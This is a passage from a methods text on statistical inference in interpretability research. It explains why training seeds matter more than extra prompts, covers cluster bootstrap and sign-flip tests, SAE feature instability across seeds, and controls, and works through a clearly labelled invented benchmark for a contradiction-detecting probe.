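Sellam and colleagues used the method to study gender bias in coreference, which here means working out which person a pronoun refers to. They trained five small classifiers, much like probes, on each BERT's frozen activations. The test sentences covered 60 occupations. The bias score, *r*, is the correlation across occupations between a classifier's gender preferences and the gender balance in US labour statistics.

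Across the BERT seeds, *r* ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. The treatment randomly swapped gendered pronouns in the training text. Sellam and colleagues gave each of the 25 BERTs extra training on the swapped text, and trained 25 new BERTs on swapped text from the start. After the extra training, *r* ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. Someone who compared one untreated BERT with one treated BERT from another seed could easily have concluded that the treatment made the bias worse.

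| Comparison | What the bootstrap resampled | Change in *r* | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training against none (paired) | BERTs and occupations | −0.162 | 0.001 |
| Swapped from the start against extra training (unpaired) | BERTs and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| The same | BERTs only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| The same | Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |

The p-value is the share of bootstrap samples in which the difference had the opposite sign. Extra training clearly reduced the bias, from an average of 0.423 to 0.261. Training on swapped text from the start may have reduced it further, but the evidence is weak.

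Resampling only the BERTs would have made this second effect look convincing. That analysis tests whether new BERTs would show the same difference on the same 60 occupations, and they probably would. It doesn't account for the chance that the result would be different with another 60 occupations.

### Why more prompts can't replace more seeds

In interpretability work, the usual mistake is to resample prompts but not training seeds. In an invented example, a researcher trains five networks from different seeds and runs a tool on 400 separate prompts for each. For every prompt, she records the tool's gain in score over its negative control. The average gains for the five networks are 0.02, 0.05, 0.11, 0.14 and 0.18, and the gain on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 0.5.

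If she pools the 2,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.5/√2,000, or 0.011, and the 95% interval is 0.10 ± 0.022. This treats the result for every prompt as independent, although results from the same network are all affected by whatever is unusual about that network.

The alternative is to use only the five averages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which dismisses a result from one seed as "an anecdote", gives the standard formula:

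x̄ ± *t* · *s*/√*S*

Here x̄ is the mean of the seed averages, *s* is their standard deviation and *S* is the number of seeds. The multiplier *t* comes from the t-distribution with *S* − 1 degrees of freedom. It is larger for five seeds (2.776) than for a very large number of seeds (1.96) because five values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. With *s* = 0.065, the interval is 0.10 ± 0.081, nearly four times as wide as the pooled one.

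The effective sample size expresses the same loss as a number of prompts. It is the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision:

N_eff = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

*N* is the total number of prompts, *m* is the number per seed, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between seeds. The denominator is the sum of one prompt's correlations with every result from the same network, which is 1 for itself plus ρ for each of the *m* − 1 others.

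In the example, the seed averages have a variance of 0.00425. About 0.0006 of this is noise left after averaging over 400 prompts, and the other 0.0036 is variance between seeds. The total variance is 0.25, so ρ is only about 0.0145. Even so, the denominator is 6.8, and the 2,000 prompts give about as much information as 294 independent ones.

A correlation of 0.0145 would be negligible with five prompts per seed, but it matters here because each prompt is correlated with 399 others. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches *S*/ρ, so even a million prompts per network could not raise it above about 344.

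#### When all networks see the same prompts

Benchmarks usually give every network the same prompts, which adds another shared effect. The result for seed *s* on prompt *p* is then the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the seed, an effect of the prompt, and an interaction, which is whatever is specific to that network on that prompt. The variance of the overall average is

Var = σ²_seed/*S* + σ²_prompt/*m* + σ²_interaction/(*Sm*)

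The number of prompts appears only in the last two terms. If the three variances are 0.0036, 0.10 and 0.146, the standard error with five seeds and 400 shared prompts is √(0.00072 + 0.00025 + 0.00007), or 0.032. A hundred times as many prompts would reduce it to 0.027, and adding still more would make no noticeable difference because only more seeds can reduce the first term.

Prompts can also be the larger source of error. Under a normal approximation, the p-values in the gender-bias study imply a standard error of about 0.027 from the 25 BERTs and 0.041 from the 60 occupations.

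Even a t-interval over seeds can be too narrow when all the networks share the same prompts. If the prompts happen to be easy, every network's average rises together, so the differences between networks don't reflect how easy the prompts are. The interval then applies only to this set of prompts. The Multi-Bootstrap includes the variation between prompts because it resamples prompts as well as seeds. However, it weights each result by the product of two random counts, which counts the variance from the interaction between seeds and prompts about three times. Its interval can therefore be somewhat too wide when that interaction is large.

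### Limits of a few seeds

The bootstrap can be unreliable with few seeds, even when seeds are the right unit to resample. In the example with five seeds, the bootstrap averages have a standard deviation of 0.026, while the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.029. The bootstrap understates the spread because it treats the five observed gains as the whole population. An analyst who multiplies 0.026 by 1.96 gets ± 0.051 instead of ± 0.081.

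The percentile interval has the same problem. Five seeds can be resampled in 5⁵, or 3,125, ways, and the middle 95% of the resulting averages runs from 0.05 to 0.15. Taking a million bootstrap samples instead of 1,000 won't help, because it only approximates this set of averages more closely.

With three seeds, the 95% percentile bootstrap interval for the mean is the range of the three scores. The chance of drawing the lowest-scoring seed all three times is 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end. If a seed is equally likely to score above or below the true mean, all three scores fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, and the nominal 95% interval then misses it.

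The table shows how these limits ease with more seeds. The coverage column shows how often a nominal 95% interval (the sample mean ± 1.96 bootstrap standard errors) would contain the true mean if seed scores were normally distributed.

| Seeds | Coverage of the bootstrap interval | Correct *t* multiplier | Smallest two-sided sign-flip p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 4.30 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 85% | 2.78 | 0.063 |
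| 6 | 87% | 2.57 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.26 | 0.002 |
| 25 | 93% | 2.06 | below 0.000001 |

The sign-flip test in the last column does not assume that the gains are normally distributed. If the tool is no better than its control and the gains are spread symmetrically around zero, each seed's gain was equally likely to have had the opposite sign. The test lists all 2^*S* combinations of signs and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the observed average.

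When the differences for all *S* seeds have the same sign, only the observed combination of signs and its mirror image give a result that extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 2/2^*S*. At least six seeds are therefore needed to reach the 5% level, because five can't reach it however large the gains are.

All five gains in the example are positive, so the sign-flip test gives p = 0.063. A t-test gives 0.026, which is lower because the test assumes that seed averages are normally distributed. Five values are too few to check that assumption.

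A bootstrap p-value is even more misleading with few seeds. Sellam and colleagues compared five of their BERTs halfway through training with the same five at the end, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy rose from 0.837 to 0.844, and the paired Multi-Bootstrap gave p < 0.001. With five seeds, a one-sided sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 1/32, or 0.031. When every seed improves, every resample of the seeds improves too, so the share of resamples with a negative difference can be zero however few seeds there are. The improvement may well be real, but five seeds are too few to justify a p-value below 0.001.

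*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) is more careful with its four training runs of an image detector. It lists all 256 possible resamples of the runs, prints the four individual results next to each interval, and treats an interval that excludes zero as a sign that these runs agree. It doesn't claim statistical significance, because four runs can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.125 even when they all agree in direction.

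Bootstrapping over seeds can understate the uncertainty in negative-control results. If a tool reports no false positives on any of five networks, every bootstrap sample also contains none, and the interval runs from zero to zero. An exact calculation gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 45%, because even if 45% of networks trained this way would produce a false positive, a sample of five would contain none about 5% of the time. With no false positives on ten networks, the limit is about 26%.

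Correcting for multiple tests also widens the intervals more when there are few seeds. If the researcher tests ten layers, a Bonferroni correction requires a 99.5% interval for each one. With five seeds, the multiplier rises from 2.78 to 5.60, and the interval in the example becomes 0.10 ± 0.163, which includes zero. With very many seeds, the multiplier would rise only from 1.96 to 2.81.

#### Simulations and remedies

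Real scores may not follow the normal distribution used in the table. *Position* (2024), a paper on benchmarks in reinforcement learning, simulated how often bootstrap 95% intervals contain the true value. The intervals became reliable only with more than 100 seeds for each combination of algorithm and environment. One likely reason is that some training runs in that field fail completely, which makes the scores very skewed. The simulations also compared several algorithms over a set of environments, which is harder than estimating one average, so 100 seeds isn't a general minimum. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that t-tests and bootstrap tests can have the wrong error rate when the data don't fit their assumptions.

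Economists face the same problem when their data come from a small number of schools or states, which they call clusters. Each trained network, together with all its prompts, is also a cluster. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, discusses intervals based on the t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one, as in the five-seed example.

The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every cluster in each bootstrap sample but multiplies all the residuals in a cluster by the same random number, usually 1 or −1. For the average gain of a few equally weighted networks, tested against zero, this amounts to the sign-flip test, so it also needs at least six seeds. In more complicated regressions, *Randomization Inference* (2024) notes that the method seems to be valid with few clusters only if the clusters are quite similar to one another.

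Confidence intervals can be far too narrow even with many clusters. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) describes this happening when a few clusters are much larger than the rest. This could occur if an analyst pools features from several SAEs and one SAE has far more active features than the others. Averaging within each SAE first gives each SAE equal weight.

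Problems also arise when only a few clusters received the treatment. For example, a comparison of two trained networks with 100 randomly initialised copies has 102 networks, but only two of them show how much trained networks differ. The wild cluster bootstrap is usually too conservative in this case and misses real effects. The jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each cluster left out in turn, is another remedy for uneven clusters, but for a plain average over equally weighted networks it gives the same standard error as the usual formula.

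### Choosing what to resample

An interpretability experiment can have several kinds of seed, and a paper that reports "five seeds" may have varied any of them.

| What gets a new seed | What changes | Claim that the interval can support |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Initial weights and data order of the network | Networks trained in this way have the property |
| Tool | Initial weights of the SAE or probe, or random choices in a circuit search | The tool gives this result consistently on this network |
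| Data draw | Prompts or passages used to fit or test the tool | The result doesn't depend on this sample of text |
| Judge | Random choices of the language model that scores the output | The score doesn't depend on one round of scoring |

Whether to resample training seeds depends on the claim. A claim that language models develop a certain circuit needs evidence from several training runs, but a test of whether one deployed model is lying can treat that model as fixed. Training the largest models several times is too expensive, so claims about them have to be limited to the one model studied.

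When seeds vary at two levels, the analyst should average over the inner level and resample the outer one. If five networks each get four SAEs, the sample size for a claim about such networks is five. Treating the 20 SAEs as independent would repeat the pooling mistake one level up. Sellam and colleagues likewise average over repeated classifier runs on the same BERT and resample the BERTs.

Sellam and colleagues also measured how much the BERTs and the classifier runs each contributed to variation in the bias score. When they averaged the classifier runs for each BERT, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.11 across BERTs. Averaging random groups of five runs, regardless of BERT, gave a standard deviation of only 0.05, so most of the variation came from the BERTs. They then trained 25 new classifiers on each of five BERTs, and the average *r* still differed by 0.203 between two of the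 five. Rerunning a classifier or probe many times on one BERT would not have revealed this difference.

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) show how much the resampling unit can matter. They transferred tools, such as a direction that makes a model refuse requests, between 11 language models and measured what percentage of the tool's effect survived. Eleven models give 110 ordered pairs, but each model is in 20 of them, so the pairs aren't independent.

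Their bootstrap therefore resamples models. It weights each pair by the product of the number of times each of its two models was drawn, so a pair counts six times if one model was drawn twice and the other three times. The resulting intervals were two to three times wider than those from resampling pairs. In one test, 16% of the effect survived on average, with an interval of 2% to 30% when they resampled pairs and −23% to 46% when they resampled models. Only the interval from resampling pairs seemed to exclude zero.

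Armstrong and colleagues also ran five seeds, which resampled the prompts but not the models. For the refusal direction, the average ranged from 53% to 55% across seeds, but the model-level interval was 37% to 70%. The spread across seeds therefore greatly understates the uncertainty about other models.

*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026), a study of benchmark questions that leak into training data, also uses the trained model as the unit of analysis. Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned two small language models on leaked questions and measured how much better they did on the original wording than on rewrites. They compared this gap with the gap for models fine-tuned on similar questions that hadn't leaked. They trained every version from ten seeds and decided in advance to average over the questions within each run.

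| Model | Average advantage | 95% interval over seeds | Seeds with an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.020 | 0.006 to 0.034 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.043 | −0.018 to 0.104 | 7 of 10 |

The larger effect is less certain because Qwen's results varied about four times as much from run to run. At this level of variation, it would take about 18 seeds for the confidence interval around an effect of 0.043 to exclude zero. Adding more questions would not have removed the differences between Qwen's runs.

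### Features that change with the SAE's seed

Runs with different seeds are easy to compare when each returns one number. An SAE returns thousands of features in no fixed order, so feature 17 in one run has no particular relation to feature 17 in another, and researchers have to match the features before comparing them. A common method is to pair the features of two SAEs one to one so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, then check how similar each pair is.

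Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their initial weights. In an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found this instability across three language models and several kinds of SAE. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than older ones trained with a sparsity penalty, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of SAE features is a useful way to divide up the activations, but shouldn't be taken as a complete list of the features the model uses.

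The amount of training data also affects reproducibility. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on part of the usual data and matched their features with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features had a strict match after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was close to the reference at these smaller amounts of data. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations almost equally well and still have mostly different features, so a narrow confidence interval for reconstruction is little evidence of whether another run would find a particular feature.

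An unmatched feature isn't necessarily a false positive. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each feature has a close counterpart in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the model's output. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but as a group they occupied similar low-dimensional subspaces from one seed to the next.

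Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another learns (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). No direction in one SAE has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any in the other, so none match at a threshold of 0.8. But both pairs span the same plane, and either can represent any activation in it. The plane is reproducible even though the choice of directions within it isn't. Training more seeds can reveal this form of non-identifiability but can't determine which pair is correct.

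The way to put an interval on SAE results therefore depends on the claim:

- For an SAE's average score, such as its mean autointerpretability score, no matching is necessary. Each SAE gives one number, and the analyst resamples SAEs.
- For a single feature, the analyst reports the share of other SAEs that contain a match. With nine other SAEs and a true share of 30%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, so ten runs in total can separate very stable features from very unstable ones but can't rank those in between.
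- For the overlap between dictionaries, five SAEs give ten pairs but only five independent runs. The analyst resamples SAEs and weights the pairs, as Armstrong and colleagues did with models, and leaves out any pairing of an SAE with itself, which would count as a perfect match.
- For a group of unstable features, the analyst compares the subspaces they span, with random subspaces of the same dimension as a negative control.

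All these intervals measure variation across SAE training runs on one fixed language model. If the claim is about language models trained in a certain way, the analyst also has to train SAEs on several such models. Feature directions can't be compared directly across these models, because separately trained models needn't use the same coordinates for their activations. Matching features by the text that activates them avoids this problem, provided that every model is run on the same text.

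## A complete protocol with a worked example

Seven of the experiments described so far tested different claims, each with its own safeguard.

| Experiment | Claim tested | Control | Held-out material | Unit resampled or repeated | Error it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Training made a property easier to read from BERT | The same probe on randomly initialised copies | A tenth of the sentences at a time | Random copy | A probe that reads a cue which training also made easier to read |
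| Korznikov and colleagues | SAE training found the model's features | SAEs with random parts | Passages not used to describe the features | SAE seed | Features that come from the text rather than from the model's training |
| Ma and colleagues | A feature represents reasoning | Ordinary text with the feature's top tokens inserted | No separate corpus | Passage | A cue that nobody thought of inserting |
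| van der Ben and colleagues | A feature's explanation score is stable | Chance overlap between lists of top features | None, since each corpus got its own descriptions | Corpus, or draw of passages | A wrong description with a stable score |
| *Pando* | A tool helps an agent predict a model | The same agent without the tool | 90 of 100 inputs per model | Fine-tuned model | A tool that helps only with planted rules |
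| Méloux and colleagues | A circuit explains how a model does a task | None | New and paraphrased prompts | Prompt | An equally good circuit that the search always passes over |
| Sellam and colleagues | Extra training reduces gender bias in BERTs | The same BERTs without it | No separate corpus | BERT and occupation | A cue that all the test sentences share |

The experiments with a negative control or a no-tool baseline show that a score well above chance means little without that comparison. They differ in what they repeated, so their intervals can support different claims. Only *Pando* and the study by Sellam and colleagues counted separately trained models as repeats. None of the seven combined hard negatives, a held-out corpus and several training runs, although a safeguard from another row would catch many of the errors in the table's last column.

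### The claim and its controls

The following benchmark and all its numbers are invented. A research group reports that a linear probe on a small language model's activations can detect when a passage contradicts itself, as in "The shop stands alone in a field. The bakery next door shares its roof."

The designer first writes down the claim that, in language models trained with a given recipe, a linear probe on one layer detects self-contradiction in English prose, including from sources it was not fitted on. The recipe is the architecture, training data and settings, so the population is every network that the recipe could produce from a different seed. The claim doesn't cover larger models or whether the networks use the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise asks researchers to state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, though it exempts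 exploratory work that only generates hypotheses.

The designer then chooses three comparisons:

- **Null model.** The group saves each network's weights before training and fits the same probe to the untrained version. Every trained network then has its own counterpart.
- **Hard negatives.** Contradictory passages often contain words such as "not", or two different numbers, as when a person has two birth dates. The designer writes cases that separate each cue from contradiction, and keeps the cases about numbers out of development. One of these hard negatives is "The shop opened in 1985 and moved in 1990."
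- **No-tool baseline.** A text classifier learns from the same labelled passages but sees no activations. It gets as much tuning as the probe.

The designer also needs to know that the benchmark can distinguish success from failure. As a positive control, the group adds a small fixed vector to the activations of every contradictory passage, which the probe should detect easily. To check for false alarms, it compares two probes fitted to two untrained networks, where the expected gain is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which looks for changes in a model's behaviour, uses a similar check that compares two samples from the same unchanged model.

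Simple mistakes can invalidate a control. In *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026), an early version of the test code reported a positive control score that matched the tested model's to four decimal places, because the code had compared the model with itself. The researchers added a rule that discards any control whose score is almost identical to the model's.

### Assigning the corpora

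Each corpus gets one job:

| Corpus | Use |
|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles and product reviews | Fit the probe and the text classifier |
| Forum posts | Choose the layer and set the probe's threshold |
| Interview transcripts | Final test |

Choosing the layer on the forum posts leaves only one layer for the final test, so the designer doesn't have to correct for testing twelve layers. The final test still covers only one new source. To support a claim about sources in general, the group would need several final corpora and a confidence interval that accounts for the variation between them.

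*Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) shows this separation in practice. The study's tool decides when a follow-up measurement is worthwhile. On the calibration data, a threshold of 0 gave false alarms in 6 of 236 negative cases, which was too many, and a threshold of 0.5 gave none. The researchers fixed the threshold at 0.5, sealed the tool's decisions, and then opened the final data once.

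The tool never recommended a measurement, so it gave no false alarms in the 244 negative cases but missed all seven positive ones.

### The metric and the decision rule

The metric is accuracy on sets in which half the passages are contradictory. For each network, the gain is the probe's accuracy minus the comparison's accuracy. The designer decides that a gain below 0.05 (five more correct answers per hundred passages) is too small to matter.

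The probe passes a comparison if the whole 95% interval for the average gain lies above 0.05, and fails if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval includes 0.05, the result is undecided. The claim stands only if the probe passes all three:

1. against the untrained networks, on ordinary passages;
2. against the text classifier, on ordinary passages;
3. against guessing, on hard passages.

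The baseline on the hard passages is guessing, because the cue points to the wrong answer there. A classifier that relies on the cue would score below 0.5, so a useless probe could easily beat it.

The three comparisons need no correction for multiple testing because the probe has to pass all of them. If its true gain in any one comparison is 0.05 or less, it has at most a 2.5% chance of passing that comparison, and so at most a 2.5% chance of passing all three. However, requiring all three also makes good probes fail more often. If a probe had an 80% chance of passing each comparison and the results were independent, it would pass all three only 51% of the time.

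The requirement is set on the gain over the control because a raw score can look good for reasons unrelated to the claim. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of programs that language models write from scientific theories, set one of its registered criteria this way. The AUC had to exceed the AUC under a deliberately shuffled alignment by at least 0.20, and it fell short in all four conditions.

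Korznikov and colleagues advise against a single pass-or-fail verdict for SAEs and recommend reading the gap on each metric separately. A pass-or-fail rule is compatible with this advice if the paper reports every gap and the group uses the rule only to decide whether it may assert its original claim.

### Why the interval must be on the paired difference

Researchers often draw one interval for the tool and another for the control, and call the tool better if the two don't overlap. This is stricter than it needs to be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error (SE) of a difference between two scores, A and B, with correlation ρ:

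SE_difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B)

Suppose both intervals extend *h* on either side of the average. The table shows how large the difference must be for the tool to count as better.

| Rule | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| The two intervals don't overlap | 2.00*h* |
| The interval for the difference excludes zero, ρ = 0 | 1.41*h* |
| The same, ρ = 0.5 | 1.00*h* |
| The same, ρ = 0.8 | 0.63*h* |

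Scores on the same networks and passages are usually positively correlated, so pairing them narrows the interval. Miller calls this improvement free. In his example, two models have equally variable scores with a correlation of 0.5. He reports that pairing cuts the variance by a third, but his formula gives a half.

Requiring the intervals not to overlap rarely makes a useless tool look good. The main danger is that people read an overlap as evidence that the tool is no better than its control. In *Pando*, on models without explanations, the agent with the gradient tool scored 77.9 ± 2.2 and the agent without a tool scored 75.0 ± 2.3. These 90% intervals overlap, and if the scores were independent, even the interval for the difference would include zero, running from −0.3 to 6.1.

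But both agents faced the same models, and both did far better on rules with one field than on rules with four. The averages for each depth imply that depth alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 between the two agents' scores. With that correlation, the interval for the difference is roughly 0.7 to 5.1, which excludes zero. *Pando* doesn't report the paired interval, so this is only an estimate, but it suggests the gradient tool's advantage was real.

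Comparing the tool's interval with only the control's average is the opposite mistake, because it ignores the uncertainty in the control's score. With independent scores, a difference of *h* would pass when 1.41*h* is needed.

In the invented benchmark, the group subtracts one accuracy from the other for each network and computes a single confidence interval from the differences. Each network counts as one observation, whereas Miller counts each test question as one. His warning about related questions still applies. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

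*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles such groups by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. The designer of the invented benchmark instead gives each network its own passages and keeps passages from the same interview together, so the differences between networks include the variation between interviews.

### Dividing the budget

The group has to decide how many networks to train and how many passages to test on each. Suppose a network costs *C*ₛ and a passage *C*ₚ. The gain has a variance of σ²_between from one network to another, and a variance of σ²_within from one passage to another within a network. With *S* networks and *m* passages for each,

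cost = *S* · (*C*ₛ + *m* · *C*ₚ)

variance of the average gain = (σ²_between + σ²_within/*m*) / *S*

More networks raise the cost and lower the variance in the same proportion, so *S* cancels when the two are multiplied. The best *m* is the one that makes this product smallest:

*m* = √((*C*ₛ/*C*ₚ) × (σ²_within/σ²_between))

If training a network costs $5,000 and a labelled passage costs 50 cents, the cost ratio is 10,000. A pilot study gives variances of 0.25 within networks and 0.0036 between them, so *m* is √(10,000 × 69.4), or about 833. The group rounds up to 834 so that exactly half the passages can be contradictory.

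Each network's average gain then has a variance of 0.0036 + 0.25/834, or 0.0039, and a standard deviation of about 0.062. With nine networks, the standard error is 0.021. Multiplying by 2.306, the value from the t-distribution for nine observations, gives a 95% interval of ± 0.048. Eight networks would give ± 0.052.

Training nine networks and testing each on 834 passages costs about $48,750. For the same money, the group could train three networks and test each on 22,500 passages, but the interval would be ± 0.149, because testing more passages can't make up for training fewer networks. The hard passages form a second set of 834, and testing the nine networks on them adds about $3,750.

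*m* doesn't have to be exact, because any value between 400 and 2,000 passages per network gives the same precision with at most 6% more resources than the best value. The number of networks is much harder to plan. If the pilot used five networks, the true variance between networks could plausibly be anything from about 0.0013 to 0.030. At the upper end, nine networks would give an interval of ± 0.13.

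An interval of ± 0.048 also limits what the benchmark can detect. The observed gain has to exceed 0.098 to pass, so a probe with a true gain of 0.10 would pass only about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the true gain has to be about 0.12. If the group considers that too demanding, it has to choose before the final test whether to train more networks or lower the requirement.

### Locking the rule and running the test once

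Before the final test, the group saves all these decisions in a file and publishes its hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) follows this procedure. Its criteria file contains the thresholds, test sets, seeds and statistics, along with the sentence the researchers will publish for each possible outcome. They never lower a threshold or add seeds after seeing the data, and they report the pilots that influenced the design.

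If a group tests at the 5% level after training networks from nine seeds, then adds nine more and tests again if the first result is not significant, its chance of a false positive rises to about 8%. It can plan for a second test by using a stricter level each time.

A locked rule also has to hold in close cases. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) required each combination of model and dataset to reach 0.013 in a preliminary check to enter the main study, and excluded one that reached 0.0128.

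The group trains nine new networks, since it chose the layer to suit the pilot networks. It fits the probes, applies the threshold from the forum posts and opens the interview transcripts. These are the invented results:

| Comparison | Probe | Comparison score | Average gain | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages, untrained networks | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.19 | Pass |
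| Ordinary passages, text classifier | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.15 | Pass |
| Hard passages, guessing | 0.47 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.08 to 0.02 | Fail |

On ordinary passages, the probe flagged 82% of the contradictions and 22% of the consistent passages. In the hard set, the contradictions contained no numbers and the consistent passages each contained two different numbers. There the probe flagged 52% of the contradictions and 58% of the consistent passages, so it probably relies heavily on whether a passage contains different numbers.

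The comparison with untrained networks couldn't reveal this problem. Training may have made it easier to read from the network whether two numbers differ, in which case a probe that uses this cue will beat the same probe on an untrained network. The problem also didn't show up in the comparison with the text classifier, which counts words and can't easily compare numbers. The probe had scored 0.74 on the hard passages from the forum posts, but those tested only words such as "not". The failure appeared only when the group tested a cue it had kept out of development.

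The results permit this conclusion:

> In nine networks trained with this recipe, a linear probe separated contradictory from ordinary passages in interview transcripts better than the same probe on untrained networks (gain 0.14, 95% interval 0.09 to 0.19) and better than a text classifier. When differing numbers no longer indicated a contradiction, the probe did no better than guessing, so the results do not support the claim that it detects contradiction.

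The group may well want to add passages with numbers to the fitting data and try again. That is reasonable, but the new probe needs a new final corpus with another unfamiliar cue, because the results on the interviews have influenced the probe's design.

### When only one trained model exists

Few groups can train a large model even twice. A group with only one model should limit its claim to that model. It can still refit the probe with several seeds and on different samples of the fitting text, but it should say that these repetitions vary the tool and not the model.

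In the invented example, testing one network on 7,500 independent passages would estimate that network's gain precisely, with an interval of about ±0.011. But gains vary between networks with a standard deviation of 0.06, so the interval would be a poor guide to the gain from another training run. The group could write: "We studied one trained model. The interval reflects the choice of test passages, and we refitted the probe from ten seeds. We did not measure variation between training runs."

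The controls can still be run with only one model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several nulls that need at most one pass through the network, such as randomizing the weights of a single block or shuffling the labels. Bootstrapping over the test passages can reuse stored activations. Hard negatives and held-out corpora work the same way with one model as with nine.

### An attempt to lock an acceptance criterion

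Locking a criterion prevents researchers from adjusting it to suit their results, but the criterion can still be faulty. In *What Survives Control Calibration?*, Uyar fixed a rule for accepting the claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. The paper is an unreviewed, single-author preprint, so its results need more caution than most.

Each candidate explanation combines one of four algorithms with a set of places in the network where its variables are supposed to be. Its score is the number of bits needed to describe the explanation, plus the number needed to correct its errors on held-out interventions. Uyar accepted a candidate only if it met three conditions:

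- its score was within 0.01 bits per example of the best candidate's;
- it beat matched nulls, such as explanations with randomly chosen places, by an amount whose bootstrap lower limit was above zero;
- it still beat them on a shifted dataset without refitting.

Uyar tried this in three settings: an artificial system with a known algorithm, a small transformer trained on indirect object identification, and GPT-2 small on the same task. Each setting had 120 candidates, and the rule accepted none of them. In the artificial system, it rejected even the correct explanation, which only tied with the nulls.

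The conditions also conflicted. In all three settings, there were too few nulls at the best candidate's level of complexity to make a comparison, and no other candidate came within 0.01 bits of the best, so no candidate could have passed. In the two trained networks, the nearest candidates that could be compared with nulls scored worse than the nulls, so they would have failed anyway. For GPT-2, 28 of the 120 candidates could not be evaluated.

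The result is therefore weak evidence against the explanations and stronger evidence against the rule. Uyar similarly concludes that anyone proposing a future standard should show that planted answers can pass it. In the invented benchmark, the planted answer is the fixed vector added to the activations. The group runs the complete decision rule on it before locking anything. If the rule rejects the planted answer, the group can still fix the rule before seeing the final corpus.

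### What to report

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist for papers that use autointerpretability scores. It has five items:

- the corpus, with its name, size and subject matter;
- the number of activating passages and how the researchers selected them, such as the top 10 from a pool of 100;
- the number of independent draws of passages, with an acknowledgement if there was only one;
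- the name and version of the model that wrote the explanations;
- at least one measure of stability, either the intraclass correlation or the overlap between lists of top features.

They also suggest a test to run before interpreting differences in score. Researchers repeat the evaluation while changing one factor, by default the random draw of passages. To pass, a score should have an intraclass correlation of at least 0.5, and the top features should overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. In their own experiments, none of the four scores reached 0.5 on either model when the draw or the corpus changed. They describe passing as a minimum condition, not proof that a score is valid.

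The checklist makes scores easier to compare, but it isn't designed to catch false positives. Researchers could complete every item for an SAE trained on a randomly initialised network. The checklist also omits the number of training runs and the model that scores the explanations, which van der Ben and colleagues kept fixed throughout.

A benchmark for false positives should therefore also report the controls, the paired gains, the number of separately trained models, and every test the researchers tried. For the invented probe, the report would include nine models, three planned comparisons, twelve layers tried on the forum posts, and one final test on the interviews.
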